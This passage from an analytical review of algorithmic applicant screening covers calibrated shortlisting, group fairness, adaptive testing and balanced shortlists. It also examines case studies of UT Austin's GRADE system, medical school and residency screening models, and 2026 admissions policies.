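Now suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with 155 qualified members. Group A has the scores given above. The score is calibrated in both groups, but it separates qualified from unqualified applicants less well in group B, where it gives 30 applicants a 0.6 chance of being qualified, 200 a 0.3 chance and 770 a 0.1 chance.

A selector who reads every file with a score of at least 0.3 reads 300 files from group A and finds 120 qualified people, or 77% of the qualified people in that group. The selector reads only 230 files from group B and finds 78, or 50%. This is the disadvantage that Garg and colleagues found for applicants with noisier information, and here it means that qualified people's files go unread. To find 120 qualified people in group B as well, reviewers would have to read another 420 files, because only one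 in ten of those files belongs to a qualified person.

Better targeting might reduce the work these extra reviews require. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how much bias affected each automated decision and sends reviewers the decisions with the largest estimates. In its tests, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed. Choosing files by group membership found 6%, no better than choosing them at random. But the method targets biased decisions, and the score in the example is calibrated for both groups. The score's weakness is a lack of information about group B, which reviewers can fix only by reading more files or asking for more evidence.

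### Calibrated subset selection

The examples so far assume that the selector knows each applicant's chance of being qualified. In practice, a selector has a score of uncertain accuracy and a limited number of past cases to check it against. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, propose a method that copes with both problems. It looks for the shortest shortlist that can be expected to contain a required number of qualified people, and it works with any existing score:

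1. The selector chooses k, the number of qualified people wanted from a pool of m applicants, and α, the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails.
2. The selector takes n past applicants whose true qualification is known and scores them with the software.
3. For each possible threshold t, the selector calculates q(t), the share of these n people who are qualified and also score at least t.
4. The selector sets the highest threshold that satisfies the condition below.
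5. Everyone in the new pool who reaches that threshold goes on the shortlist.

q(t) ≥ k/m + √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

The term k/m is the share of the pool that must be both qualified and shortlisted. The square root is a safety margin, in case the score looked better on past applicants by chance than it really is. The margin covers every threshold at once, so the selector can choose the best one without weakening the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, the shortlists will contain k or more qualified people on average. This holds even if the score is poor, though the shortlist will then be longer.

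Suppose the programme with 1,000 applications wants 90 qualified people on its shortlist, with 90% confidence. If it knew each applicant's chance of being qualified exactly, it would read 200 files. With 10,000 past cases that resemble the current pool, the margin is 0.012, so the programme must aim for 102 qualified people and read about 241 files. With 1,000 past cases, the margin is 0.039, so it must aim for 129 and read about 474 files. Most of the additional files come from the applicants with a 0.05 chance.

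Even 1,000 cases may be hard to collect, because they must be a random sample of applicants, including people whom the selector would normally reject. Records of admitted students are not enough. Wang and colleagues also assume that new applicants resemble past ones and do not adapt to the software, so a sudden change in how people write their applications could invalidate the guarantee.

The guarantee can only be an average over many pools. If every applicant in one year's pool of 100 is certain to be qualified, and every applicant in the next year's has only a 5% chance, a selector who wants five qualified people should shortlist five in the first year and all 100 in the second. Software that gives everyone the same score may be perfectly calibrated over the long run, but the selector cannot use it to tell the two years apart. Any fixed length of shortlist will be too long or too short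 by at least 47 people in one of them. Wang and colleagues provide a weaker bound for a single pool. For a target of 90, the bound is 69 qualified people with 80% confidence. For a target of five, it falls below zero, so it tells a small department nothing about any particular year.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on US Census records, using employment as a stand-in for being qualified. They adjusted the data so that about 20% of people were employed, then drew pools of 100 and aimed to shortlist five qualified people from each with 90% confidence. Their method met this target more often than the guaranteed 90%, including when they replaced some of the scores with random noise. Three common approaches without such a guarantee, including treating the raw scores as correct, did not find enough qualified people. A simpler method with the same guarantee also succeeded, but its shortlists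 were longer unless the scores were pure noise.

As Wang and colleagues made the scores less accurate for non-white people only, the basic method shortlisted fewer of them. A variant sets a separate target and safety margin for each group. If the employer has less data about a group, or less accurate scores, the variant shortlists more of its members until the expected number of qualified people is high enough. The employer then has to review more applications because of the uncertainty, which gives it a reason to collect better data. The extra reviewing could be substantial for a small group. With 100 past cases, the safety margin is 0.12, so if 15.5% of the group are qualified, the method cannot guarantee finding even a quarter of them.

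Other methods instead guarantee a limit on the share of unqualified people on the shortlist. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) describes one that works as applications arrive one by one. On a public recruitment dataset of 1,500 entries, the method kept that share close to its 20% target. This limit protects reviewers' time, but a shortlist can meet it and still omit most of the qualified applicants.

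### Unfairness within a group

*On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows how a calibrated score can rank the members of one group in the wrong order. Suppose that the original pool of 1,000 has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and that the top 300 divide as follows.

| Score | Group A: qualified | Group B: qualified | Everyone: qualified |
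|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 0.3 | 40 of 160 (25%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The score might reward a kind of experience that is a good sign in group A but not in group B. A selector who reads only the top 100 files would then shortlist people from group B who have a 20% chance of being qualified and reject others from that group who have a 50% chance. The selection rate is 10% in both groups, so the impact ratio is 1, and an auditor who compared only selection rates would not detect the problem.

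Okati and colleagues' remedy is to merge neighbouring score levels until, within every group, a higher score never goes with a lower chance of being qualified. In the example, merging the top two levels gives 300 people a score of 0.4, which happens to be correct for both groups. The selector can no longer tell these people apart, so finding 60 qualified people takes 150 reviews instead of 100.

A selector that used group membership could do better. By reading the 80 high scorers from group A and 20 of the lower scorers from group B, it would find 66 qualified people in 100 reviews. Okati and colleagues avoid this because, for privacy or legal reasons, the software may not have access to group membership. The selector still needs past applicants' group membership to decide which levels to merge.

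Every merger discards information, so merging should go no further than necessary. Okati and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the solution that keeps the most levels. They show that the obvious procedure, repeatedly merging any two neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order until none remain, can merge too many levels, because it is sometimes enough to merge one of the two with the level above it.

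They tested it on Census data, again with employment standing in for qualification. With 15 score levels, more than 30% of non-citizens were at a level where non-citizens were more likely to be qualified than those at some higher level. This almost never happened to people born in the United States. The problem was more common with finer scores, affecting under 5% of people when there were ten or fewer levels but over 12% when there were 40. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because a small group has few members at each level. A reversal also harms someone only when the threshold falls between the two levels. Correcting the reversals made shortlists only slightly longer, so the added length may be much smaller in real data than in the example above.

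### How many tests to give each applicant

A full review is a noisy assessment, and a selector can often request another. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, ask how many tests an employer should give when each has some chance of being wrong. In one of their examples, each test is wrong a third of the time and the employer can give an average of 18 tests for each person it hires. If half of the candidates are skilled, the best fixed policy is to give everyone three tests and hire those who pass all three. About 11% of the people hired are unskilled, and the employer hires only 30% of the skilled candidates it tests.

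The policy wastes information by rejecting anyone who fails a test, even though someone who passes two tests and fails one has a two-thirds chance of being skilled, compared with one-half for a new candidate. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose deciding after every test. The employer rejects a candidate who is less likely to be skilled than a new one, hires a candidate whose chance of being skilled is high enough, and otherwise gives another test. If the employer hires at a chance of eight-ninths, 11% of those hired are still unskilled, but the employer now hires 53% of the skilled candidates and uses 9.3 tests per hire instead of 18. Most of the reduction in tests comes from stopping early, since a three-test policy that stopped at the first failure would need 10.7 per hire. The larger benefit is that a single failure no longer rules out someone who has already done well.

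The same rules produce unequal results if the tests are noisier for one group. Suppose group B is as skilled as group A, but its tests are wrong 40% of the time. Under the three-test policy, the employer hires 22% of skilled candidates from group B, compared with 30% from group A. Of the people hired, 23% from group B are unskilled, compared with 11% from group A. Cohen and colleagues prove that with equal numbers of tests and the same pass mark, the noisier group always has higher rates of both errors. They warn that an employer who later fires more people from that group may wrongly conclude that the group is less able.

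Adaptive testing keeps unskilled people to about a tenth of those hired from either group, but the employer still hires only 35% of group B's skilled candidates, compared with 53% of group A's, because a skilled person in group B is more likely to fail the first test and leave. Cohen and colleagues suggest rejecting members of the noisier group less readily. If the employer tolerates one more failure from group B, it hires 58% of the group's skilled candidates, but the average number of tests per group B candidate rises to about 10.5, compared with 2.8 in group A. When quality varies continuously, a group whose errors have twice the variance needs twice as many interviews for its final estimates to be equally accurate.

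These calculations assume that each test's errors are independent. Three professors who read the same reference letter may all misjudge it for the same reason, so their readings provide less information than three independent tests. PhD programmes also usually choose everyone they will interview in advance, which rules out adaptive testing. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) studies this situation and looks for the smallest set of candidates whose interviews would reveal the best hiring decision. Interviewing even an impressive candidate has no value here if the result could not change the decision.

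An employer need not ask every applicant for the same evidence. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who sees work history and credentials but must judge other qualities from cover letters and take-home assignments, which some applicants can inflate with less effort than others. As these differences in effort grow, such materials become less useful, and the best policy approaches selection on credentials and history alone. A two-track policy captures nearly all the remaining value. It accepts applicants with the strongest records without asking for these materials, and it lets some of those below the cut-off qualify by submitting materials that meet a set standard. The model assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at inflating an application is unrelated to ability. It counts applicants' effort against a policy, but not reviewers' time.

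Qian and Yu also describe a model by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) in which a firm pays to evaluate applicants. As AI makes application materials less informative, the firm relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have been good matches. A fairly cheap intermediate assessment can give these applicants another chance.

### When reviewers stop before the end

Reviewers do not always work down a ranking. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) worked with the human-resources department of a large European company. Its officers chose how to sort the candidates, sometimes by last name, and aimed to spend about a minute on each. Some officers searched the whole pool, while others stopped once they had enough people who met the basic requirements.

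When a reviewer stops before reading every file, the reading order determines which applicants are considered. In the pool of 1,000, a reviewer who wants 60 qualified people can stop after 100 files if they read in order of score. In alphabetical order, they must read about 387 files, and the 613 unread files contain 95 qualified people who lose out because of their surnames. Reading 100 files in order of score also misses 95 qualified people, but most of them had lower chances of being qualified.

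Alvarez and colleagues simulated pools of 120 candidates competing for six places, three of them reserved for a protected group. They compared choosing the best six with taking the first six who were good enough. When strong candidates were common, the two methods produced shortlists of similar quality but often with different people on them, and the second method might never reach the best candidate's application. If the order in which applications were read was even moderately related to quality, stopping early did little harm.

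They then added fatigue, so that errors grew with each file. Two identical candidates could receive different scores because one came later, even though the shortlist still met its quota for the protected group. When strong candidates were rare, a tired reviewer who searched the entire pool sometimes chose worse people than one who stopped early. This result depends on a severe assumption about fatigue. In one version, the typical error reaches 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the last file, which would come after two hours of work at a minute per candidate. Alvarez and colleagues do cite some direct evidence that order matters. In work by Echterhoff and colleagues with college admissions officers, the same applicant did better after weaker applicants than after stronger ones.

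In interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), one participant said that page two of a list could hold as many qualified candidates as page one, but they would get no offer because they were not at the top. A job seeker suggested choosing at random when hundreds are qualified and the employer will interview ten. Random selection stops the same people from being missed every time, as they would be if every employer sorted by surname, but it does not reduce the number of people missed.

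### When the manager repeats the software's judgement

Some employers try to protect an underrepresented group by putting equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that this may not lead to equal hiring even if the manager is unbiased. Suppose men and women are equally good but 70% of the applicants are men. To shortlist equal numbers, the software must set a lower threshold for women, so the women on the shortlist have lower scores on average. A manager who values exactly what the software measures will hire 70% men, the same share as without the balanced shortlist. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the software's, half of the people hired will be women, and real cases lie between these two extremes.

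Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated where they lie using records of 799,000 applicants to 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. A typical job attracted 233 applicants. About 36 passed the first screen, seven passed the first interview and two received offers. The records contain decisions but no scores, so the researchers trained one model to predict the recruiters' screening decisions from résumés and job descriptions and another to predict the managers' decisions. Because managers saw only shortlisted applicants, the researchers gave more weight to those who had been unlikely to reach the shortlist.

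The two sets of predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public-relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because technical skills are easier to see on a résumé. For jobs where women were a minority of applicants, the researchers calculated the effect of a balanced shortlist. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of finalists. In engineering, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. Engineering, where women were scarcest, therefore ended furthest from an equal share of finalists, although it also had the largest gain over women's share of applicants.

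Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose complementary screening, in which the software shortlists equal numbers of men and women, choosing those whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. Of the seven methods they compared in simulations, this one produced the highest share of women among those hired, with little loss of quality. Making the shortlist match the gender mix of the applicants slightly reduced the share of women, because women in these data already passed the first screen at a higher rate than men.

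Their model also suggests that complementary software can improve quality. If the software and the hiring manager judge applicants less similarly, but each remains as accurate as before, their combined judgements provide more information about each applicant. A full review that merely repeats the software's score adds little. This is a reason not to train screening software to imitate the manager, even though the manager's past decisions are easy to obtain.

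None of the eight companies changed its shortlists for the study. The manager model was only moderately accurate. Given one candidate the manager had passed and one the manager had rejected, it ranked them correctly 68% of the time. Both models also used the same résumés, but real managers learn things in interviews that résumés don't contain, so the true correlation may differ from 0.43. The records did not include job performance, so the quality results use invented values for true quality. Parasurama and Ipeirotis also assume that managers do not judge people differently when they know the shortlist has been balanced. They cite research in which affirmative-action programmes led people to doubt the competence of those thought to benefit. A manager who reacted this way would hire fewer women than the simulations predict.

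## Case reports of screening systems in graduate and medical admissions

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used the GRADE system for seven years to decide which PhD applications needed a full review. Two New York medical schools and a hospital training programme have also published tests of their screening software. These reports describe real applicants, but they share the weakness that people who had built each system also evaluated it, mainly by whether it agreed with human reviewers. None of the tests measured how well the selected applicants later performed.

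### How GRADE scored applicants

The department received about 200 PhD applications a year in the early 1990s and nearly three times as many two decades later. Every file got at least two full reviews, and some borderline files got five. A review typically took 10 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer then scored the applicant from 0 to 5.

Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe the system they built to reduce this work. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 and the committee's decision on each. GRADE uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of an application and converts the total into a probability of admission:

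p(admit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and w·x is the weighted total. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Training finds the weights that minimise this quantity:

Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The term yᵢ is +1 if the committee admitted applicant i and −1 if it rejected them, so the sum over applicants grows when the model's predictions are wrong. The sum over weights, multiplied by λ, penalizes large weights. This penalty makes the model sparse by giving a weight of exactly zero to any feature that adds little. GRADE gave a non-zero weight to only 58 of its 427 features.

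GRADE's features came from marks, test scores, previous universities, research area, preferred supervisor and reference letters. Test scores were represented by whether they reached certain thresholds, such as the 70th, 80th or 90th percentile in the quantitative part of the GRE, so the system could learn that a good enough score mattered more than an exceptional one. The designers condensed the words in each applicant's letters into 50 numbers. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection.

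The designers left out statements of purpose because they did not improve the predictions. The designers also had no reliable way to extract publications, awards, referees' identities or the subject of an applicant's first degree.

The applicant's last university was among the most heavily weighted features. Faculty sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other", and GRADE also used each university's record of past admissions. To avoid overreacting to a few cases, it blended that record with a starting assumption:

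estimated admission rate = (α + number admitted) / (α + β + number of applicants)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 9, which is like adding ten imaginary applicants of whom one was admitted. A university with no past applicants then gets an estimate of 10%. A university with five admissions from ten applicants gets 30%, and one with no admissions from ten gets 5%. GRADE used the corresponding log odds as a feature. An applicant from a university with a low past admission rate starts at a disadvantage because of earlier decisions about other applicants.

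### Full reviews and checks in 2013

In 2013 the committee used GRADE on all 588 applications. The software converted each probability into a score from 0 to 5, based on the applicant's rank among all past and present applicants, and listed each application's two strongest and two weakest attributes. The score determined how much reading each of the nine committee members had to do.

| Band | GRADE score | Files | Files per reviewer | Required reading |
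|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely admit | Above 4.4 | 27 | 3 | Check |
| Possible admit | Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | 16 | Full review |
| Likely reject | 3.83 or below | 413 | 46 | Check |

In a check, the reviewer looked for information the model lacked, such as publications, awards, well-known referees or an unusual home university. Reviewers did not have to enter a score if they agreed with GRADE's, but if they disagreed, they were supposed to read the whole file and enter their own. The committee then re-sorted the applicants, using GRADE's score wherever no person had entered one. It assigned 103 second-round reviews to files near the boundary for admission, or somewhat further away if a reviewer had disagreed significantly with the software. The whole committee then met to make the final decisions.

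Reviewers gave 362 files only a check. If they read all 148 possible admits in full, they must also have read in full 78 of the 440 files marked for checking, or 18%, so the checks were more than a formality for at least some files. The records cannot show how many of the 362 would have fared better with a full review.

### How much reviewing time GRADE saved

Waters and Miikkulainen report that the committee needed 362 full reviews in 2013, or 0.616 per applicant. In 2011 it carried out 1,125 reviews of 545 files, or 2.06 per applicant. They report a 71% reduction in reviews per applicant, though the reduction calculated from these figures is 70%. They also estimate that reviewing took 145 hours in 2013, 74% less than the 549 hours it would have taken under the traditional process.

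The 549 hours and the 145 hours are both estimates. The first assumes that full reviews took about a third longer before GRADE's ranking and comments shortened them to an average of 20 minutes. The second is the total for 362 reviews of 20 minutes and 362 checks of four minutes. It leaves out 150 further reviews by committee members who had not followed instructions. These reviews took faculty time, although Waters and Miikkulainen call them unnecessary. The table shows how the saving changes with these assumptions.

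| Assumption | Hours with GRADE | Hours under the traditional process | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 145 | 549 | 74% |
| Including the 150 extra reviews | 195 | 549 | 65% |
| Including them, with no change in reading speed | 195 | 412 | 53% |

The saving is large on any of these assumptions, but much of it comes from dropping the rule that two people read every file. Without any software, one full 20-minute review of each of the 588 files would have taken 196 hours, and a second reading of 103 borderline files would have added 34 hours. A department considering a system like GRADE should compare it with this simpler alternative as well as with its old process.

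### How well GRADE predicted decisions

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly. Waters and Miikkulainen point out that predicting rejection for everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time, so GRADE was right about only 16 more applicants. The published counts of 92 admissions and 546 rejections add up to 638, but the pool had 588 applicants. The percentages fit 496 rejections, so 546 is probably a misprint.

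Accuracy is a poor measure when most applicants are rejected, and GRADE did better at the extremes. It could identify about 10% of the admitted applicants without including anyone the committee rejected, and about half of the 496 rejected applicants (248) with almost no mistakes. But the committee put 413 files in the likely-reject band, so about 165 of them were outside the range where the model was nearly always right. The process depended on reviewers' checks to catch mistakes in those files.

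Reviewers saw GRADE's score before deciding whether they agreed with it. If they agreed, that score determined the applicant's place in the next ranking. The 87.1% therefore measures agreement with decisions that GRADE had helped to make. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told the news site Inside Higher Ed that learning an algorithm had rejected someone would inevitably bias how a reviewer saw the file. The 2013 data cannot show how strong this effect was.

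The department's 2012 test was cleaner because reviewers did not see GRADE's output. Every file got one full review, and no more if both the reviewer and GRADE favoured rejection. This reduced the number of reviews by 24%. However, Waters and Miikkulainen give detailed prediction results only for 2013.

GRADE's score came within 0.2 points of the human score on 40% of files, while human reviewers came that close to each other 50.3% of the time. When GRADE and a reviewer disagreed, GRADE tended to give the lower score. The largest gaps were for applicants who scored between 1 and 2 from GRADE and between 2 and 4 from reviewers, perhaps because the reviewers could see publications. Many of these applicants were rejected anyway, but the errors were largest in the score range where a full review was not required.

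### What zero weight on gender and ethnicity shows

When the designers gave GRADE the applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin, it assigned those features zero weight. Waters and Miikkulainen concluded that the department's decisions were based on academic merit. The result is some evidence against a large, direct preference for one gender or ethnic group among applicants who were similar on the other features, but it does not rule out bias through those other features.

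Suppose a committee admits 20% of applicants from most colleges but only 10% of equally good applicants from women's colleges. Half of the women who apply attended a women's college. A model that knows each applicant's college doesn't need gender to predict these rates, so it gives gender zero weight. But the admission rate is still 15% for women and 20% for men, an impact ratio of 0.75. Critics of GRADE raised this possibility for women's colleges and historically Black universities. Reference letters could have a similar effect, because referees tend to describe men and women differently.

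A zero weight is even harder to interpret in a sparse model, because a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions by more than the added penalty. If few members of a group applied, even a real difference in how the committee treated them might not improve the predictions enough. A zero weight for national origin is particularly weak evidence of equal treatment, since GRADE's other inputs included residency status and previous universities, which may convey some of the same information.

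A direct audit would have compared scores and selection rates by group. Manish Raghavan, then a doctoral student at Cornell who studied algorithmic bias, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have done this.

### Criticism and the end of GRADE

GRADE attracted little public attention until late 2020. Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the system on Twitter on 30 November, the day before its designers were due to give an online talk to Maryland's physics department. Musthafa argued that letters and personal statements exist partly to help applicants with weaker marks, and that GRADE defeated this purpose. GRADE ignored personal statements and used letters only for patterns of wording associated with past decisions.

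Rolston objected that the model would reproduce any biases in the committee's earlier decisions. He also argued that admissions, unlike recognising dogs in photographs, has no correct answers to check the model's output against. His department received more than 800 graduate applications a year, and he said it would never use such a tool.

The Texas department announced during the talk that it had stopped using GRADE. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reproduces the announcement, which cited the potential to "encode bias" and the department's commitment to addressing a lack of diversity in the field. The university later gave a different reason, that changes in data and software had made GRADE difficult to maintain. It said the department had used GRADE from the 2013 to the 2019 academic years and stopped in early 2020, months before the public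 criticism. The criticism therefore prompted the announcement but probably not the decision to stop.

Miikkulainen told The Register that the process had not added any bias that the designers could measure. He noted that few techniques for measuring bias existed in 2013, and he cited the zero weights on gender and ethnicity. This is a narrower defence than saying the decisions were fair, because a system that adds no bias can still repeat the committee's. The university emphasised that at least one faculty member had evaluated applicants at every stage, though that evaluation could be a check lasting a few minutes.

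By the time GRADE ended, the department was receiving more than 1,200 applications a year, about twice as many as in 2013. The designers had expected the model to improve as each year's decisions added to its training data. GRADE would have influenced some of those decisions, so later versions could have learned partly from its own earlier scores. The university declined to tell The Register whether it had retrained the system on applicants' data or told applicants that software was scoring them.

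### New York University's randomised trial

New York University's Grossman School of Medicine tested its screening software more rigorously. In *Artificial Intelligence Screening of Medical School Applications* (2023), Triola, Reinstein and colleagues describe a model that recommends whether to interview an applicant, hold the application for further review or reject it. They trained the model on the decisions of 99 faculty screeners, then tested it on 2,910 applications from the training years and 2,715 from the 2018 cycle.

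GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, a guide from a company that sells application advice, summarises the results. The area under the curve was about 0.83 for invitations and rejections, so given one applicant the faculty had invited and one they had not, the model ranked the pair correctly about 83% of the time. For the hold category, it was only 0.62 to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. GRADE also had trouble predicting decisions about applicants in the middle of the range. This pattern supports having people handle uncertain cases, though it may partly reflect disagreement among the people who made the original decisions.

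In the 2019 admissions cycle, the researchers ran a randomised trial in which faculty screened some of roughly 3,700 applications and the model screened the rest. The two methods did not differ significantly in the overall share of applicants they recommended for interview. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants comparable and avoids GRADE's problem of reviewers seeing the score first.

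Even with similar overall rates, the two methods might have chosen different people or different shares of each group. The trial's size also limited the differences it could detect. If each method screened half of the applications and faculty recommended 30% of applicants, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about four percentage points. For a group that made up a tenth of the applicants, the difference would have had to be about 13 points for the same chance of detection.

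The school now uses the model for initial screening, but a committee still decides whom to interview and admit. Marc Triola, who led the project, acknowledges that the model has the biases of the faculty who trained it as well as their strengths.

### Two-thirds fewer files at the Zucker School

At the Zucker School of Medicine, software removes 3,000 to 3,500 of about 5,000 applications a year before the committee reviews the rest. Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, estimate that a faculty member takes about 20 minutes to screen an application. At that rate, the software saves 1,000 to 1,170 hours of faculty time a year.

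Keir and colleagues developed a model to predict whether the school had invited an applicant to interview, using data on 22,258 applicants over five years. Its 20 inputs included marks, test scores, hours of volunteering and research, and whether the applicant was African American, Latino or Native American. One of the most important inputs was a strong connection to the school, such as a relative on the staff. A model that favors applicants with such connections may accurately reflect the school's past decisions, but few people would consider that preference fair.

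The model matched the school's decision for 88% of applicants outside its training data. It recommended 74% of the applicants the school had invited to interview, and 63% of those it recommended had been invited. The researchers then simulated its use on 6,092 applications from the 2020–2021 cycle. The software recommended an interview or a rejection when its confidence was high and passed the other 1,689 applications to human evaluators. The combined process was 96% accurate.

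Keir and colleagues also report that 97% of the combined process's rejections were correct. The process rejected about 5,100 people, so the other 3% is roughly 160 applicants, or 15% of all those the school had invited. The 97% figure is high mostly because a selective school rejects so many applicants anyway.

Another limit is that the human decisions on deferred files seem to count as correct by definition. If so, all of the errors came from the software. The school had not invited about 100 of the 412 people the software recommended for interview, or nearly a quarter. In live use, the committee can correct these mistakes because it reviews the software's recommendations as well as the deferred files. The other 160 errors would be among the rejections, which the committee does not routinely review.

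The model was less likely to reject African American and Latino applicants than applicants overall. It was somewhat less likely to recommend African American applicants for interview, but recommended Latino applicants at an equal or higher rate. Native American applicants did worse than applicants overall on both measures. There were only 36 of them in the 2020–2021 cycle, and the published table lists three (8%) as invited, compared with 26% of all applicants. However, the table is hard to reconcile with the accuracy results, because it shows 1,582 invitations in total and those results imply about 1,050.

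Keir and colleagues attribute the results for Native American applicants to the lack of data and recommend that a person review all of their applications. The same remedy follows from the models of less informative scores, which support more human reading for the group whose scores are least informative. Because there are so few Native American applicants, these reviews would take the school about 12 hours a year.

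Supporters of these systems stress their consistency, since software gives the same answer every time. The Zucker study found that applicants whose rubric scores from human evaluators fell between 30 and 40 had about an even chance of an interview, so which evaluator read a file may have mattered a great deal. But Keir and colleagues warn that consistency could make systemic bias worse. A mistaken rule in the software affects every applicant it applies to, whereas one person's prejudice affects only some applicants when several people screen them.

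The model also could not use personal statements or reference letters, which make up a considerable part of the human score. An applicant whose main strengths were in those documents would have to reach the committee on other grounds before anyone considered those strengths.

### Recovering rejected residency applicants

Software can also increase the number of applications that get a second look. Burk-Rafel, Reinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Decision Support Tool*, built a model for a large internal medicine residency programme. They used 8,243 applications from three years, 1,235 of which had led to interview invitations. In the 2021 cycle, programme directors screened applicants as usual, then used the model to search among those they had rejected and invited 20 of them to interview.

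In *Using Machine Learning in Residency Applicant Screening* (Academic Medicine Podcast, 2021), Burk-Rafel explains how the model found 20 applicants whom the programme had just rejected. Many of them had attended less prestigious medical schools or had lower scores on licensing exams. Although the model was trained on the programme's past decisions, it combines more than 60 features and learns how reviewers usually treated similar applicants. It can therefore identify someone whom a reviewer judged unusually harshly, perhaps because one weak number stood out. It is much less able to identify people whom reviewers had always undervalued, because its training data contain the same mistake.

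The directors changed their minds and invited 20 applicants when they looked again, but some of those invitations might have come from the second look itself. To test this, the programme could have also asked directors to reread a random sample of rejected files and compared how many applicants they invited from each set.

Burk-Rafel also described how the model could save time by rejecting applicants. With 2,000 applications and 300 interview places, it could screen out about 1,500 people, 98% of them correctly. At the threshold he cited, the model identifies 91% of the applicants the programme would invite, so about 27 of the 300 would lose their interviews. This use could wrongly exclude more people than the software recovered in 2021. The programme chose the more cautious use, which required extra reading but could not take an interview away from anyone the directors had already selected.

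The comparison should also account for how programmes screen without AI. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation* (2025), a review by Sumner, Howell and colleagues, cites evidence that between 30% and 65% of residency applications are rejected before anyone considers the whole file, often because of a simple cut-off score. A model that weighs 60 features could improve on that, but the research gives little evidence about fairness. Only three of the 12 studies in the review explicitly modelled bias, and all three analysed the language of reference letters. None of the nine models for predicting interviews or rankings included an explicit analysis of bias.

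### Practice and policy in 2026

Screening software has continued to spread in medicine. In October 2025, Hoover, Greene and colleagues reported in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Screening and Selection of Medical School Applicants* that Geisinger's medical school had begun using AI to help with its growing number of applications. Residency programmes have adopted AI on a much larger scale. GradPilot reports that about 1,500 of them, or 30%, used Cortex in the first cycle after it became free to all programmes in July 2025. Cortex organises transcripts, letters and experiences for human reviewers and does not itself reject applicants. An audit found persistent errors in how it standardised transcripts, though the vendor says it has corrected them. Such errors matter even when software doesn't reject anyone, because a reviewer who relies on the summary may never see the original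 grade.

In graduate admissions more broadly, the evidence about staff opinions is better than the evidence about how many programmes use these tools. *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports a February 2025 survey by the testing organisation ETS and NAGAP, an association of graduate admissions professionals. Respondents rated possible uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). They gave an average of 2.89, close to "likely ethical", to using AI for a first evaluation of an application before a human evaluation, and 1.54 to using it to judge an application without further human evaluation. The survey did not specify how thorough the human evaluation should be, so the higher rating could cover both a full review and a brief check like those at Texas.

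The survey went to 1,207 members, of whom 206 answered at least part of it. About 73% of respondents agreed that AI would make it easier to evaluate candidates over the next two to four years, and 71% disagreed that it would make admissions fairer. Only 23% felt they understood AI bias well enough to use that knowledge in decisions. Members with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The answers are also nearly two years old, and AI has changed quickly since then.

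Some universities now prohibit the kind of screening that GRADE performed. The University of Washington's *Guidance on the Use of AI for Graduate Admissions Committees* (2026) bars AI from ranking, selecting or eliminating candidates and from making subjective judgements about their potential. Programmes must disclose any use of AI on their application page and review it every year for possible bias. The guidance also calls for a yearly log of tools and prompts, which would help applicants who appeal and auditors reconstructing what happened.

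Software could still influence who gets a full review under the policy. Programmes may use AI to summarise applications and to flag issues such as marks below a threshold. If a busy reviewer stops reading flagged files, the flag has the same effect as an automatic rejection. To prevent this, the guidance requires a person to verify every flag and summary, and instructs programmes to check whether some groups are flagged more often. It also says that summaries should never replace reading the application. Without records of how long reviewers spend on each file, it would be hard to tell whether committees follow that advice.

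Medical schools have more freedom. The six principles in AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence and Medical School Admissions and Selection* (2024) include protecting against bias, telling applicants how AI affects their assessment, using human judgement and monitoring results. The principles do not forbid schools from using software to rank applicants or recommend rejection.

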